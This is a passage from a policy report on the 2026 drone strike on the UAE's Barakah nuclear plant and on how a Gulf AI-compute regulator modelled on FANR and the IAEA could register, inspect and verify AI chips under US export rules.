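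Grossi was more cautious than the governments, saying there was "a presumption" about where the attack came from but that the IAEA lacked the evidence to blame Iran. By the summer, nobody had independently verified who was responsible. There is stronger evidence for the launch site than for the attacker's identity, though it too rests on Emirati tracking data.

### The IAEA mission after the strike

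At the UAE's request, the IAEA sent six people for eight days to examine the response. They visited the damaged areas and the emergency facilities and met senior staff from FANR and the plant. World Nuclear News reported their conclusions on 21 October 2026. The team found that the plant had restored off-site power quickly and that FANR had overseen the event effectively. It also recognised improvements to procedures, staff training and the resilience of important infrastructure.

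The team recommended:

- stronger arrangements for emergency preparedness and response
- more reliable and resilient critical infrastructure
- better coordination between the organisations involved, so that safety and security measures work together

The recommendation on infrastructure most directly addresses the failure, in which a single drone hit equipment outside the inner perimeter and cut off a reactor's external power supply. FANR can require the operator to add power lines, move equipment further apart or put barriers around it.

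Coordination is harder because the armed forces handle defence against drones. FANR regulates the operator's guards and fences but cannot inspect an air-defence battery. It still needs to know how likely a drone is to get through to judge how much backup power the plant needs, and the military may not want to share that information.

Al Kaabi responded that the UAE had a "robust and comprehensive" emergency system and had applied the IAEA's seven pillars for nuclear safety in wartime. The agency drew up these principles, which include keeping a plant physically intact and its off-site power secure, after Russia invaded Ukraine. Grossi had told the IAEA's board that the strike undermined several of the pillars. That is compatible with Al Kaabi's statement, because the attacker broke the principles and the UAE tried to uphold them.

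### Were Barakah's critics right?

Paul Dorfman, the British academic who founded NCG, wrote the group's 2019 report on Barakah. He criticised the lack of a core catcher and warned that armed groups or hostile states might attack reactors in such a tense region.

The strike showed that this warning was reasonable. Grossi said afterwards that the UAE "never imagined in their wildest dreams" that someone would attack Barakah, according to World Nuclear News' *Military action near nuclear plants puts external power needs in spotlight*. That is hard to accept, because in December 2017 the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group at war with the UAE, claimed to have fired a missile at the plant during construction. The UAE denied that any missile had reached the country, but the claim alone should have prompted it to plan for an attack.

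Al Kaabi responds to such fears by saying that these plants "are built to withstand strong attacks". This is true of the reactor buildings, whose walls can withstand the impact of a large airliner, but the drone cut the power without touching them. Defenders of the plant can answer that the backup systems worked and nothing leaked. That defence holds for one drone but is weaker for an attack that hits the outside power supply and the diesel generators together, which Barakah has not faced.

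The strike provides less evidence about the core catcher, which matters only after a meltdown, because unit 3's fuel stayed cool. But a blackout can lead to a meltdown, and an attacker has now shown how to bring a reactor one step closer to a blackout. A core catcher is hard to add to a finished reactor, so this risk is mainly a reason to protect power supplies better. Grossi saw no need for a major overhaul of international design standards and put more emphasis on emergency preparedness.

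In March 2019, Reuters reported that Qatar had written to the IAEA to complain that Barakah threatened the region's stability and environment. The plant is closer to Doha, Qatar's capital, than to the city of Abu Dhabi. Qatar warned that a radioactive plume could reach Doha in 5 to 13 hours and that a leak could ruin the region's water supply, because the Gulf states get most of their drinking water from desalinated seawater. It asked the IAEA to help create a framework for nuclear safety in the Gulf. The UAE rejected the complaint and said it was committed to the highest safety standards.

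The complaint had an obvious political motive, since the UAE, Saudi Arabia and two other states were boycotting Qatar at the time and Qatar had good reason to embarrass them. But Qatar's motives don't affect whether wind could carry fallout to it or whether its water supply is vulnerable. Grossi told the Security Council that a direct hit on Barakah might require evacuations, sheltering and food restrictions, which is consistent with the concerns in Qatar's letter.

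The strike released no radiation, so it did not test Qatar's forecast. But it strengthened the case for the regional arrangements Qatar had asked for, because a neighbour with only a few hours' warning needs fast, accurate information. Some of these arrangements already existed. The IAEA's reviewers had praised the UAE in 2015 for taking part in a joint emergency plan of the Gulf Cooperation Council, and Bahrain's delegate told the Security Council that the UAE had contacted its neighbours immediately after the strike. A neighbour relying only on FANR's first public statement would not have known that one reactor was running on its emergency generators.

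## Who oversees AI compute in the Gulf now?

In March 2026, two months before the war reached Barakah, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). It was clear which Emirati office regulated Barakah, but responsibility for AI compute, meaning the specialised chips and the data centres that hold them, is much more scattered. The United States decides which Gulf companies may have the best chips, and the companies keep the records of where the chips are. The published terms of the chip deals give Gulf authorities only a vague role in the checking.

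### How much compute is there?

In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents announced a plan for 5 gigawatts (GW) of AI data centres on a ten-square-mile site in Abu Dhabi. At full capacity the data centres could use a quarter as much power as the whole country now demands, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). That much power is nearly the full output of Barakah's four reactors.

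Very little of the campus exists yet. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building for OpenAI at a cost of $30 billion. The two buildings for the cluster's first 200 megawatts (MW) are finished, and engineers are starting to test them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Those 200 MW are 4 percent of the campus's planned capacity.

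The rest may not go on the same site. Sources told Reuters that after the Iranian attacks, officials began planning a network of data centres across the country, some of them underground or inside mountains. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned. If the sources are right, the compute will be harder to bomb but harder to inspect, because an inspector would have to visit many protected sites.

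Saudi Arabia's plans are just as large. Humain, the state-backed AI company, intends to build more than 6 GW and is trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors, the Saudi newspaper Al Eqtisadiah reported in September 2026. It has started much smaller, building the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus on the Red Sea coast with a partner, DataVolt, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026).

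The plans also call for far more chips than the United States has publicly approved. In November 2025 it allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Each chip needs very roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. By that estimate, 35,000 chips would use about a third of the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi, and the full 5 GW could power about 2.5 million.

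### Who owns it?

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. At the launch in May 2025, he spoke as chairman of the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Abu Dhabi created the council in 2024 to set the emirate's policies on AI research, infrastructure and investment.

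The person who controls the country's main builder of AI data centres also chaired the council that sets AI policy in the emirate where it is building them. The nuclear programme kept these roles further apart because FANR and ENEC are separate organisations, although the same man leads the governments behind them.

G42 is building the Emirati campus but will operate it with several American companies. G42's partners in Stargate UAE include Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and Japan's SoftBank, according to a G42 statement in AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*.

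Saudi Arabia has a similar arrangement. Humain belongs to the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs. He also chairs the Saudi Data and AI Authority, the government's main AI agency, which both promotes the technology and sets rules for it.

The rulers may still be well informed despite these close ties. The president of the UAE can ask his brother how many chips G42 has. But a private answer leaves no record for a foreign government to check, and nobody outside the ruling circle would learn whether it was accurate.

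### What does the United States control?

American companies design most of the best AI chips, so the US government can block exports of those chips. The Biden administration offered the UAE compute with conditions attached to the export licences, as CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* describes. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would scrap Biden's plan for a worldwide licensing system, but older rules still required a licence for every sale to the UAE or Saudi Arabia. Approvals came slowly, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, and G42 and Humain waited until November for theirs.

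The Commerce Department made those approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, was to monitor whether the companies complied, according to Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*. The announcement did not include the requirements, and *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), an analysis from the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, urged the department to publish them. Outsiders cannot tell whether G42 has to report every chip it moves between buildings or only a total once a year. They can read what the UAE promised in the nuclear 123 agreement because it is a public treaty.

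**The July rule.** In July 2026 the United States made access much easier for the UAE, though not for Saudi Arabia. Some buyers no longer need a licence for advanced AI chips, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026):

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces
- G42 and its cloud company, Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries

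Everyone else in the UAE still needs one, including state-owned corporations and the government's contractors. A company can ask to join the list, and the US Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. No Emirati authority has a formal role in the procedure.

The July rule approves companies rather than specific sites, and the address column in the Federal Register table is blank for both G42 and Core42. By contrast, each of FANR's licences for Barakah covers a particular activity at a particular site. The July rule also sets no limit on how many chips the approved companies can buy, and it doesn't require them to report where the chips are or to admit inspectors. The companies may have accepted such terms privately, and the conditions of the November 2025 licence probably still cover the chips G42 bought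 under it.

American officials lose some information under the rule. The bureau expects it to eliminate about 50 licence applications a year across all the goods it covers. Officials could use each application to ask where the goods were going and to attach conditions. Exporters must still keep records of what they ship to Abu Dhabi, but those records don't show where a chip is two years later.

The approval of G42 and Core42 is also temporary, expiring on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau decides otherwise. If the two have not become American companies by then, they will have to apply again. G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, which cites Bloomberg.

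A customer can rent a chip over the internet without importing it, so a Chinese company could train a model in Abu Dhabi on chips it is not allowed to buy. In November 2026 the United States restricted this too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires the owner or operator of a data centre anywhere in the world to have a licence to use such chips to supply a "significant" amount of compute to any company that is based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper sees in an online store.

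*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", an American measure of computing power. That is about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, or fewer than half as many of the newer Blackwell chips. A Chinese customer that rented 1 percent of the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi would exceed it. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so the UAE could not avoid the threshold by splitting its campus into linked sites. Operators who already supply more than this amount have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

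The rule applies to G42 as well, because the July approvals did not override American restrictions on how buyers use the chips. Operators must now investigate who their customers are and who owns them, directly or indirectly. This makes the operator the first to check, as the nuclear law does at Barakah, but the government agency that can demand the evidence is in Washington.

The bureau's reach inside the UAE is limited. It keeps an export control officer in the country and works with Emirati authorities to stop buyers from diverting American goods. But American officials have no police powers in Abu Dhabi and cannot enter a data centre there without permission. The strongest step they can take is to stop future sales, which is a serious threat to a country that has filled only a small part of its planned data centres and will have to replace its chips every few years. That threat is less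 useful for finding out what is happening to the chips already there.

### What has G42 agreed to?

G42 has accepted conditions to get American technology. It removed equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. The following year, the UAE government agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres, Reuters reported. The UAE and U.S. governments also promised to strengthen know-your-customer checks on anyone who wants to use the Abu Dhabi campus. They reserved its compute for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce.

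G42 runs its chips under security rules that it calls the Regulated Technology Environment. The Free Press Journal's *America Opens The Gate For Advanced Chips To G42* reports that G42 developed these rules and the Commerce Department approved them. In February 2026 G42 built monitoring into its data centres to American specifications, according to The Next Web. Bloomberg's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports that American and Emirati officials met the next month, and that the State Department then acknowledged G42's progress and promised continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance".

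The State Department also said that G42 and its American partners were exploring a "common operating picture", a military term for a single display that shows everyone the same current information. If it showed the location and use of each chip, American officials could check G42's claims without waiting for a report. It is unclear how far this has got. In November 2025, G42 said that its chip licence built on a common operating picture developed with the United States, but four months later the State Department described it as something the companies were exploring.

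These measures could be strict, and G42 has a strong commercial reason to follow them because it could otherwise lose its supply of chips. But the company wrote the rules, runs the data centres and collects the data, and the only government known to have approved the arrangement is a foreign one. At Barakah, both FANR and the IAEA check the operator's accounts.

### Who has which information?

Data centre operators almost certainly have the best records of AI chips in the Gulf. They need the serial number and position of each server to repair it, claim on its warranty and bill the right customer. But one company may own the building, another may own the chips, and a third may rent the chips and sell access to its own customers. The building's owner can measure how much electricity a hall uses but may not know whether the chips are training a model or answering questions from the public.

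The table compares what each party can probably see and do in the UAE. The first row follows from the American rules, and the others from how data centres and governments normally work.

| Party | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Licence applications, export records, and whatever companies must report to it | Refuse, restrict or end access to new chips |
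| G42 | Its buildings, their power use, its own chips and its direct customers | Move chips, cut the power or turn customers away |
| American cloud companies and OpenAI | The chips they own or rent, and their own customers | Stop serving a customer |
| Emirati authorities | Import records, and whatever companies tell them | Use general laws, or give orders to companies close to the state |

None of the parties in the table automatically has a complete record of the AI chips in the UAE. The Commerce Department could add up exports to the country, but the total would not account for chips smuggled in or out. G42 could list its own chips, but not necessarily Amazon's. Only the UAE government has legal authority over every data centre in the country, so only it could require all the owners to contribute to a single list.

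### What can Gulf authorities do?

Several public bodies in the UAE do work related to data centres. The Abu Dhabi council handles AI strategy and investment. In 2020 the cabinet set up a federal Cybersecurity Council, which works to protect the country's networks. A 2021 law created the UAE Data Office to oversee personal data protection.

None of these subjects is quite the same as overseeing compute. A cybersecurity specialist might test whether hackers can get into a data centre without recording how many chips it holds. A data protection official would want to know whether a hospital's records were safe there, but would have little reason to ask whether anyone was training a powerful AI model in the next hall.

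The UAE's trade controls are more directly relevant to AI compute. In its rule of July 2026, the United States praises them and mentions controls on military equipment, missile technology, nuclear technology and "other sensitive items". AI chips could fall into the last category, but the rule does not specify this, nor does it name the Emirati authorities that work with the American officer. Even if those authorities record every chip that enters or leaves the country, their records would not show who is using it.

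The published American rules and announcements do not identify a Gulf body with a legal duty to count AI chips, enter data centres or publish what it finds. Such a duty could still exist under domestic law or a confidential order to the companies. But FANR's duties to license, inspect and publish are all in a law that foreigners can read, so it was possible to notice when FANR did less than the law required. A secret duty to inspect data centres might help the UAE government but would do little to reassure anyone else.

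The November rule gives Gulf governments a reason to want their own information about who uses their data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it could respond by restricting their exports to the United States or requiring new licences for chips. The UAE could therefore face these measures because of what a data centre's customers do, even if only the operator and its American partners know about those customers.

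A sale of G42 would make this more awkward. The Emirati government can now learn a great deal through Sheikh Tahnoun. If American companies bought a majority of G42, Washington would have more direct power over the largest operator in the UAE, while the Emirati government could rely less on family ties and would depend more on whatever information its laws entitle it to request.

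## Which parts of the nuclear path could a Gulf compute regulator copy?

If the UAE passed a law entitling it to know which AI chips it hosts and who uses them, the office enforcing that law would face some of the problems FANR faced in 2009. Researchers have already published comparisons of chips to uranium, chip registries to nuclear material accounts, and data-centre inspections to the IAEA's. The comparisons with FANR's own law, recruitment and use of the Korean review are this report's inferences from the Barakah record.

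### Promises in exchange for technology

The UAE's promise not to enrich uranium worked as a trade because the United States had technology the UAE wanted, the UAE gave up little by making the promise, and outsiders could check whether the UAE kept it.

American leverage over AI chips is probably even stronger. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide for each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, compared with one to three companies at many steps of the AI chip supply chain. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so buyers have to keep buying new ones.

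Belfield proposes to build a treaty on this leverage. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, member states would sell large quantities of the best chips only to countries that meet agreed safeguards. Belfield expects some resentment and names the UAE and Saudi Arabia as importers that could "chafe" at the limits.

Giving up enrichment was a small sacrifice for the UAE. A comparable promise on AI is harder to find, because the country wants to train and run models. A promise to be open about its computing would be easier to make than a promise to go without it. The government could promise to register every large group of chips, admit inspectors and turn away customers that American rules exclude. It could also ask for a clause like the one it got in 2009, which entitles it to talks if a neighbour gets better terms.

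The timing is worse than it was for the nuclear programme. The UAE made its nuclear promises before it had a supplier, whereas the United States has already given up some bargaining power by letting G42 and Emirati government agencies buy advanced chips without individual licences. But the approvals for G42 and its cloud company expire in April 2027, which gives both governments a natural date to discuss new terms.

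### A law before the buildings

The UAE passed its nuclear law before any operator was running a plant there, so no operator had weaker rules to defend. G42, by contrast, is already building and running data centres, but the finished buildings account for only 4 percent of the Abu Dhabi campus's planned capacity. A law passed in 2027 would therefore take effect before most of that capacity is built.

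The way FANR began regulating hospitals and factories may be a better model for a compute regulator than the way it licensed Barakah. Existing users of radioactive sources had 12 months to comply with the new law, and data-centre owners could have the same.

Two provisions of the nuclear law are worth copying almost unchanged. The law covers the free zones, and it requires the operator to give FANR whatever information FANR needs, including suppliers' trade secrets. The duty to share information would matter even more in a data centre, where the building, the chips and the customers' contracts may belong to different companies.

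Some published research supports giving the job to one office. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Several of those on domestic safety recommend a single outside oversight body with a clear mandate, often using the American nuclear and aviation regulators as models. The UAE learned the same lesson in 2006, when the IAEA found that the country had five radiation regulators with poorly defined roles.

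A compute regulator would have much less time than FANR had:

| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| UAE nuclear policy to first operating licence | 11 years 10 months |
| UAE nuclear law to first construction licence | 2 years 10 months |
| UAE nuclear law to first licence of any kind for Barakah | 5 months |
| Announcement of the Abu Dhabi campus to its first two finished buildings | Less than 19 months |
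| One generation of Nvidia data-centre chips to the next | 1 to 2 years |

In the time the UAE took to get from a nuclear policy to an operating licence, a company could build seven such pairs of buildings, one after another. If a new generation of chips came out every two years, the chips would change six times in that period. Rules that named particular chips would soon be out of date, so the law should define the chips it covers by their performance, as American export rules do.

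But the twelve years mostly reflect how long it takes to build a reactor and train people to run it. A regulator that only has to register chips could work much faster. FANR issued its first licence for Barakah before it had written a regulation on the subject.

International arrangements take longer. Belfield notes that the IAEA's model agreement on inspections came about 13 years after the agency's founding. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) estimates that the most important tools for checking compliance with an AI treaty, such as meters built into chips, will take six to eight years or more to develop and deploy. By then, much of the Abu Dhabi campus could be running on chips without such meters. A Gulf state that waited for these tools would miss the period when a law is easiest to introduce.

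### Whom could it hire?

FANR recruited people who had regulated reactors for decades, but hardly anyone has done the equivalent job for compute. Ansari found that the rules in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on figures companies report about themselves. None of the three has an independent technical way to check those figures.

Several professions already have some of the necessary skills. Data-centre engineers can find a server and read its power meter. Export-control officers can trace a shipment through several companies, and bank compliance staff can find out who really owns a customer. FANR's safeguards staff built the national register of nuclear material, which may be the closest anyone in the Gulf has come to a compute registry, a national record of which AI chips are in a country, where they are and who controls them. Lending a few of these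 people to a new office might save it a year.

A compute regulator would struggle most to hire specialists who can work out from technical evidence what thousands of chips have been doing. Most people with that skill work for AI companies or chip makers. The Gulf states can afford high salaries, but so can those companies. FANR and ENEC avoided a bidding war over Emirati graduates by offering comparable terms. A compute regulator could try the same arrangement with G42, but could not make one with every AI company in California.

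A good Emirati engineer who starts in compute regulation now could catch up with the leading specialists, because even they have only a few years' experience. FANR's first trainees did not have this advantage, since they worked beside people with decades of experience.

### Is there a review to borrow?

FANR could rely on the Korean review for much of its work because South Korea's experts had already examined largely the same design as Barakah's. Data centres should suit this approach, since companies build them from the same few types of chips and racks everywhere. A thorough review of one site would largely apply to another.

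No such review exists. The nearest equivalent is the U.S. Commerce Department's approval of G42's security rules. FANR would accept a Korean conclusion only if the reviewers had clearly explained its technical basis, and an approval without published reasons does not meet that standard. An Emirati regulator could ask Washington for the underlying assessment in confidence. It would still have to keep in mind that the department also decides on chip sales, much as the Korean reviewers' country was also selling the reactors.

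This is the hardest part of the nuclear path to copy, but a small regulator could manage without it, because an office that counts chips doesn't have to decide whether a complicated design is safe.

### Accounts for every chip

Chips suit nuclear-style accounting better than uranium powder does, because each chip is a separate object that a manufacturer can number. The equation FANR uses for fuel assemblies therefore works for chips too. Belfield and Ansari both compare chip registries to nuclear controls, and Ansari expects registries to be feasible in the near term. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global registry backed by a chain of custody, a record of who is responsible for a chip at each stage.

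Belfield thinks a first international registry would need reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. A Gulf regulator could compare its import records with those reports. The UAE already helps the IAEA make similar comparisons by volunteering lists of the nuclear equipment it has imported.

A compute regulator would have far more items to count than the nuclear regulator does. Barakah's four reactor cores hold 964 fuel assemblies. If the reactors have refuelled about nine times between them and replaced 80 assemblies each time, their pools hold another 720 or so, for a total of about 1,700. A 5 GW campus would hold an estimated 2.5 million chips, assuming 2 kilowatts each. That assumption fits server makers' ratings of roughly 130 to 140 kilowatts for a rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips, which is just under 2 kilowatts per chip, not counting the building's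 cooling.

| | Barakah | A 5 GW campus |
|---|---|---|
| Items to account for | About 1,700 assemblies | About 2.5 million chips, in 35,000 racks |
| New items in a normal year | About 210 | About 75,000, if 3 percent of chips need replacing |
| Smallest loss that matters | Two used assemblies, with enough plutonium for a bomb | No agreed figure |

There would be about 1,500 chips for every fuel assembly. On these assumptions, about as many replacement chips would arrive at the campus in a day as new assemblies arrive at Barakah in a year. Belfield gives a much higher figure, tens of millions of "H100-equivalents" for a 5 GW data centre in 2030, but that unit measures performance, so one newer chip counts as several.

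A database can easily hold 2.5 million entries, but inspectors can't look at 2.5 million chips. They would have to pick some at random from the registry and check that each was where it should be. If a share *p* of the chips is missing, the probability that a sample of *n* chips includes at least one missing chip is:

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

For a 95 percent chance of finding one, inspectors need to check about 3 divided by *p* chips.

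| Chips missing from 2.5 million | Share missing | Chips to check |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 1% | About 300 |
| 5,000 | 0.2% | About 1,500 |
| 350 | 0.014% | About 21,400 |

If each check took five minutes, three inspectors could examine 1,500 chips in about a week and 21,400 in about 15 weeks. Belfield argues that random audits would probably be enough, because a data centre that can train a leading model needs a great many chips. The arithmetic supports this for large diversions, but less so for a diversion of 350 chips, which is roughly the amount of Blackwell computing power above which the United States now restricts rentals to Chinese companies.

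Clerical errors would complicate the inspectors' work. If the registry had the wrong location for one chip in a thousand, a sample of 1,500 would turn up one or two discrepancies even if nobody had taken any chips. Inspectors would need time to trace each one, and the regulator would need a rule for when a discrepancy becomes serious. The IAEA has such a rule for plutonium because physicists know roughly how much a bomb requires, but nobody has an equivalent figure for chips.

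### A chip keeps no record of its work

Used nuclear fuel contains evidence of how it was used, including plutonium that was not there when it arrived, but a chip looks the same after a month of training a model as it does after a month of answering shoppers' questions. Its owner may keep software logs, but can also delete or falsify them. A customer can also misuse chips without moving them, so every chip could be accounted for while a banned company rented half the building.

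Published work identifies verification as the main weakness of the nuclear comparison. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that inspectors can hold nuclear states to account because they can count centrifuges and measure uranium, but that no equivalent measure exists for an AI model's abilities. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't prove that it lacks one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly argues that trained experts can check nuclear measurements against objective standards. Ansari adds that chips give off no radiation, so a border detector would not detect smuggled ones.

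Chips leave some physical signs while they are working. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, detected hidden training from the electric current supplied to a single chip running a small model, although the method could fail without warning if the operator tampered with the recordings used for comparison. A result from one chip does not show that the method would work on a campus of 2.5 million, and a regulator should not base its first rules on it.

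### Who would review the regulator?

The foreign specialists who reviewed FANR could compare it with written IAEA standards and with regulators they had run themselves. A compute regulator would have no equivalent of the IAEA to invite and no agreed standards for reviewers to use.

Ansari points to the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) as a possible model. Its members agree on common rules against money laundering and then review one another. This process puts much more pressure on a state than a voluntary IAEA safety review does. In 2022, for example, FATF put the UAE on its list of countries under increased monitoring, which makes foreign banks more cautious, and removed it in 2024 after reforms.

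Belfield describes a related proposal for an International AI Organisation, which would certify whole jurisdictions rather than inspect individual companies. This approach would suit the Gulf states because a national regulator would have a clear role in it.

Until such a body exists, a Gulf regulator could invite its own reviewers, such as data-centre auditors, nuclear safeguards specialists and chip-security engineers from several countries. They would have no common standard and would probably disagree about good practice. Their report could still be useful if the regulator promised in advance to publish it in full.

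### The argument over an "IAEA for AI"

The larger debate is about whether the world needs an international agency to oversee AI. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed a body modelled on the IAEA. Afina and Lewis (2023) objected in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that nuclear technology and AI were very different. Belfield later acknowledged that supporters had offered no substantive plan at the time, and set one out. Belfield's proposed agency would write standards, monitor AI companies and data centres, and help countries share the benefits of AI.

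Belfield answers three common criticisms. The first is that governments don't agree on the danger, and Belfield replies that tests of new models will produce evidence. The second is that AI is intangible software. Belfield accepts that this is true of a finished model but points out that training one takes expensive equipment and a huge amount of power. The third is that the IAEA has failed, and Belfield replies that it has been remarkably successful according to most assessments.

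The objection about software remains serious. A finished model is a file, which can be stolen without moving any chips. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that better algorithms can improve AI without more chips. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, which weakens the assumption that training requires one big, visible site. It is unclear whether models trained this way can keep up with the leading ones. If they can, counting the chips in large data centres will cover a shrinking part of the risk.

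Supporters also disagree about how much an agency could achieve. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage supports the idea of such an agency and thinks the comparison between nuclear material and compute is better than many people believe. But he points out that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran, and "bombs are still falling". Accurate inspection reports do not determine what governments do next. This worry is smaller for the Gulf's chips, because the United States could stop selling them, an obvious response that doesn't require force.

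Inspections can also expose secrets. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Inspectors could have told an underground test from an earthquake, but they could also have spied. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. Daley expects the same conflict over AI and calls the comparison with arms control "methodological, not strategic", because a country that expects a lasting lead in AI may see no reason to accept limits.

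Inspections in Abu Dhabi could expose trade secrets, because the host country's inspectors would be visiting the servers of American companies. OpenAI is unlikely to want an Emirati official near hardware that holds its models, since a copied model can be used elsewhere. KEPCO had trade secrets at Barakah too, but stealing them would not have given anyone a working reactor. An Emirati law would need to let inspectors identify the chips and read the power meters without giving them access to the models or to customers' data.

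Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose AI arms control in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. Their argument starts from AI's potential to greatly increase a state's power. Political interest in oversight has still grown. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body.

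Hatz's review finds that the nuclear comparison can help even where the technologies differ, because it shows both what might work and what won't. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) takes this approach further by assessing 24 of the IAEA's verification tools one at a time.

Much of the argument concerns rival powers that want to hide things from each other. A Gulf regulator would have an easier job, because it would be checking companies on its own territory that need its permission to operate. The critics are right that models can be copied and algorithms improve, which limits what a chip count can achieve but doesn't make counting impossible. Ansari similarly concludes that domestic regulation can work with existing tools, while a treaty between rivals needs tools that nobody has finished building. Even an agreement between Washington and Beijing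 would depend on other countries that host the relevant chips, Daley notes, and the UAE plans to be one of the biggest of those hosts.

### The smallest credible regulator

A minimal regulator would start with a public law requiring anyone in the country who owned or operated more than a set amount of AI computing power to register it. The threshold could match the American rule on remote access, so that companies had to do the calculation only once. A university with 50 chips would be exempt.

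Operators would report each chip's serial number, owner, building and rack, and the customers who rented more than the threshold. They could report changes monthly, as nuclear operators do for nuclear material. The regulator would publish national totals but keep the locations secret because, after the Iranian attacks of March 2026, a public list of data-centre addresses could help an attacker choose targets.

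Inspectors would have the right to enter any registered site, or any site they suspected should be registered, with or without notice. They would choose chips from the registry and find them in the building, then choose chips in the building and look them up in the registry, because checking only from the registry would miss unregistered chips. They would also compare the site's electricity bill with its declared stock. If a hall used 50 megawatts but declared only 10,000 chips, which should need about 20 megawatts, the operator would have to explain the difference.

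About 30 people might be enough at first, roughly the size of FANR's nuclear safety department in 2011. Foreign specialists could lead the technical work while Emiratis learned it, and experienced Emiratis from FANR and the customs service could run the registry from the start. If the office cost $15 million a year, an annual fee of about $150 per chip would cover its budget, assuming the 100,000 chips that the campus's first 200 megawatts could power. At 2.5 million chips, the fee would fall to $6. Funding is not an obstacle, because these fees are small compared with the tens of thousands of dollars that an advanced chip costs.

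The office should not report to the council that promotes AI investment in Abu Dhabi or to anyone who runs G42. It should also avoid some of FANR's weaknesses. The law could require it to publish the number and size of the discrepancies it finds each year and let companies and the public challenge its decisions before someone other than its own board. Foreign reviewers could visit every two years.

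### What could it detect?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates two tasks. Inspectors have to check that companies use their declared chips as they claim, and that nobody is using chips in secret. A registry helps mostly with undeclared use, and only within one country.

| Event | Would the regulator notice? |
|---|---|
| A company ships 5,000 registered chips abroad | Probably, at the next large sample |
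| An operator leaves a 50 MW hall off the registry | Probably, from electricity records |
| A smuggler takes 100 chips | Probably not |
| A banned customer rents chips through a front company | Sometimes, if staff investigate who owns the customer |
| A permitted customer trains a dangerous model | No |
| Someone copies a finished model | No |
| The government hides its own chips | No |

The regulator could add other methods as they mature. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would record the data entering and leaving a group of chips, so that inspectors could later check what the chips had done. The design does not address undeclared chips, so a registry would complement it. But Baker and colleagues warn that people will probably be able to evade such methods until researchers make much more progress.

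They consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews much closer to being ready for use. An engineer who has worked in a data centre for a year may know things that a power meter would not reveal. In the Gulf, though, many of those engineers would be foreigners whose residence permits depend on their jobs. A promise of confidentiality would mean little to them unless the law also let them stay in the country after reporting their employer.

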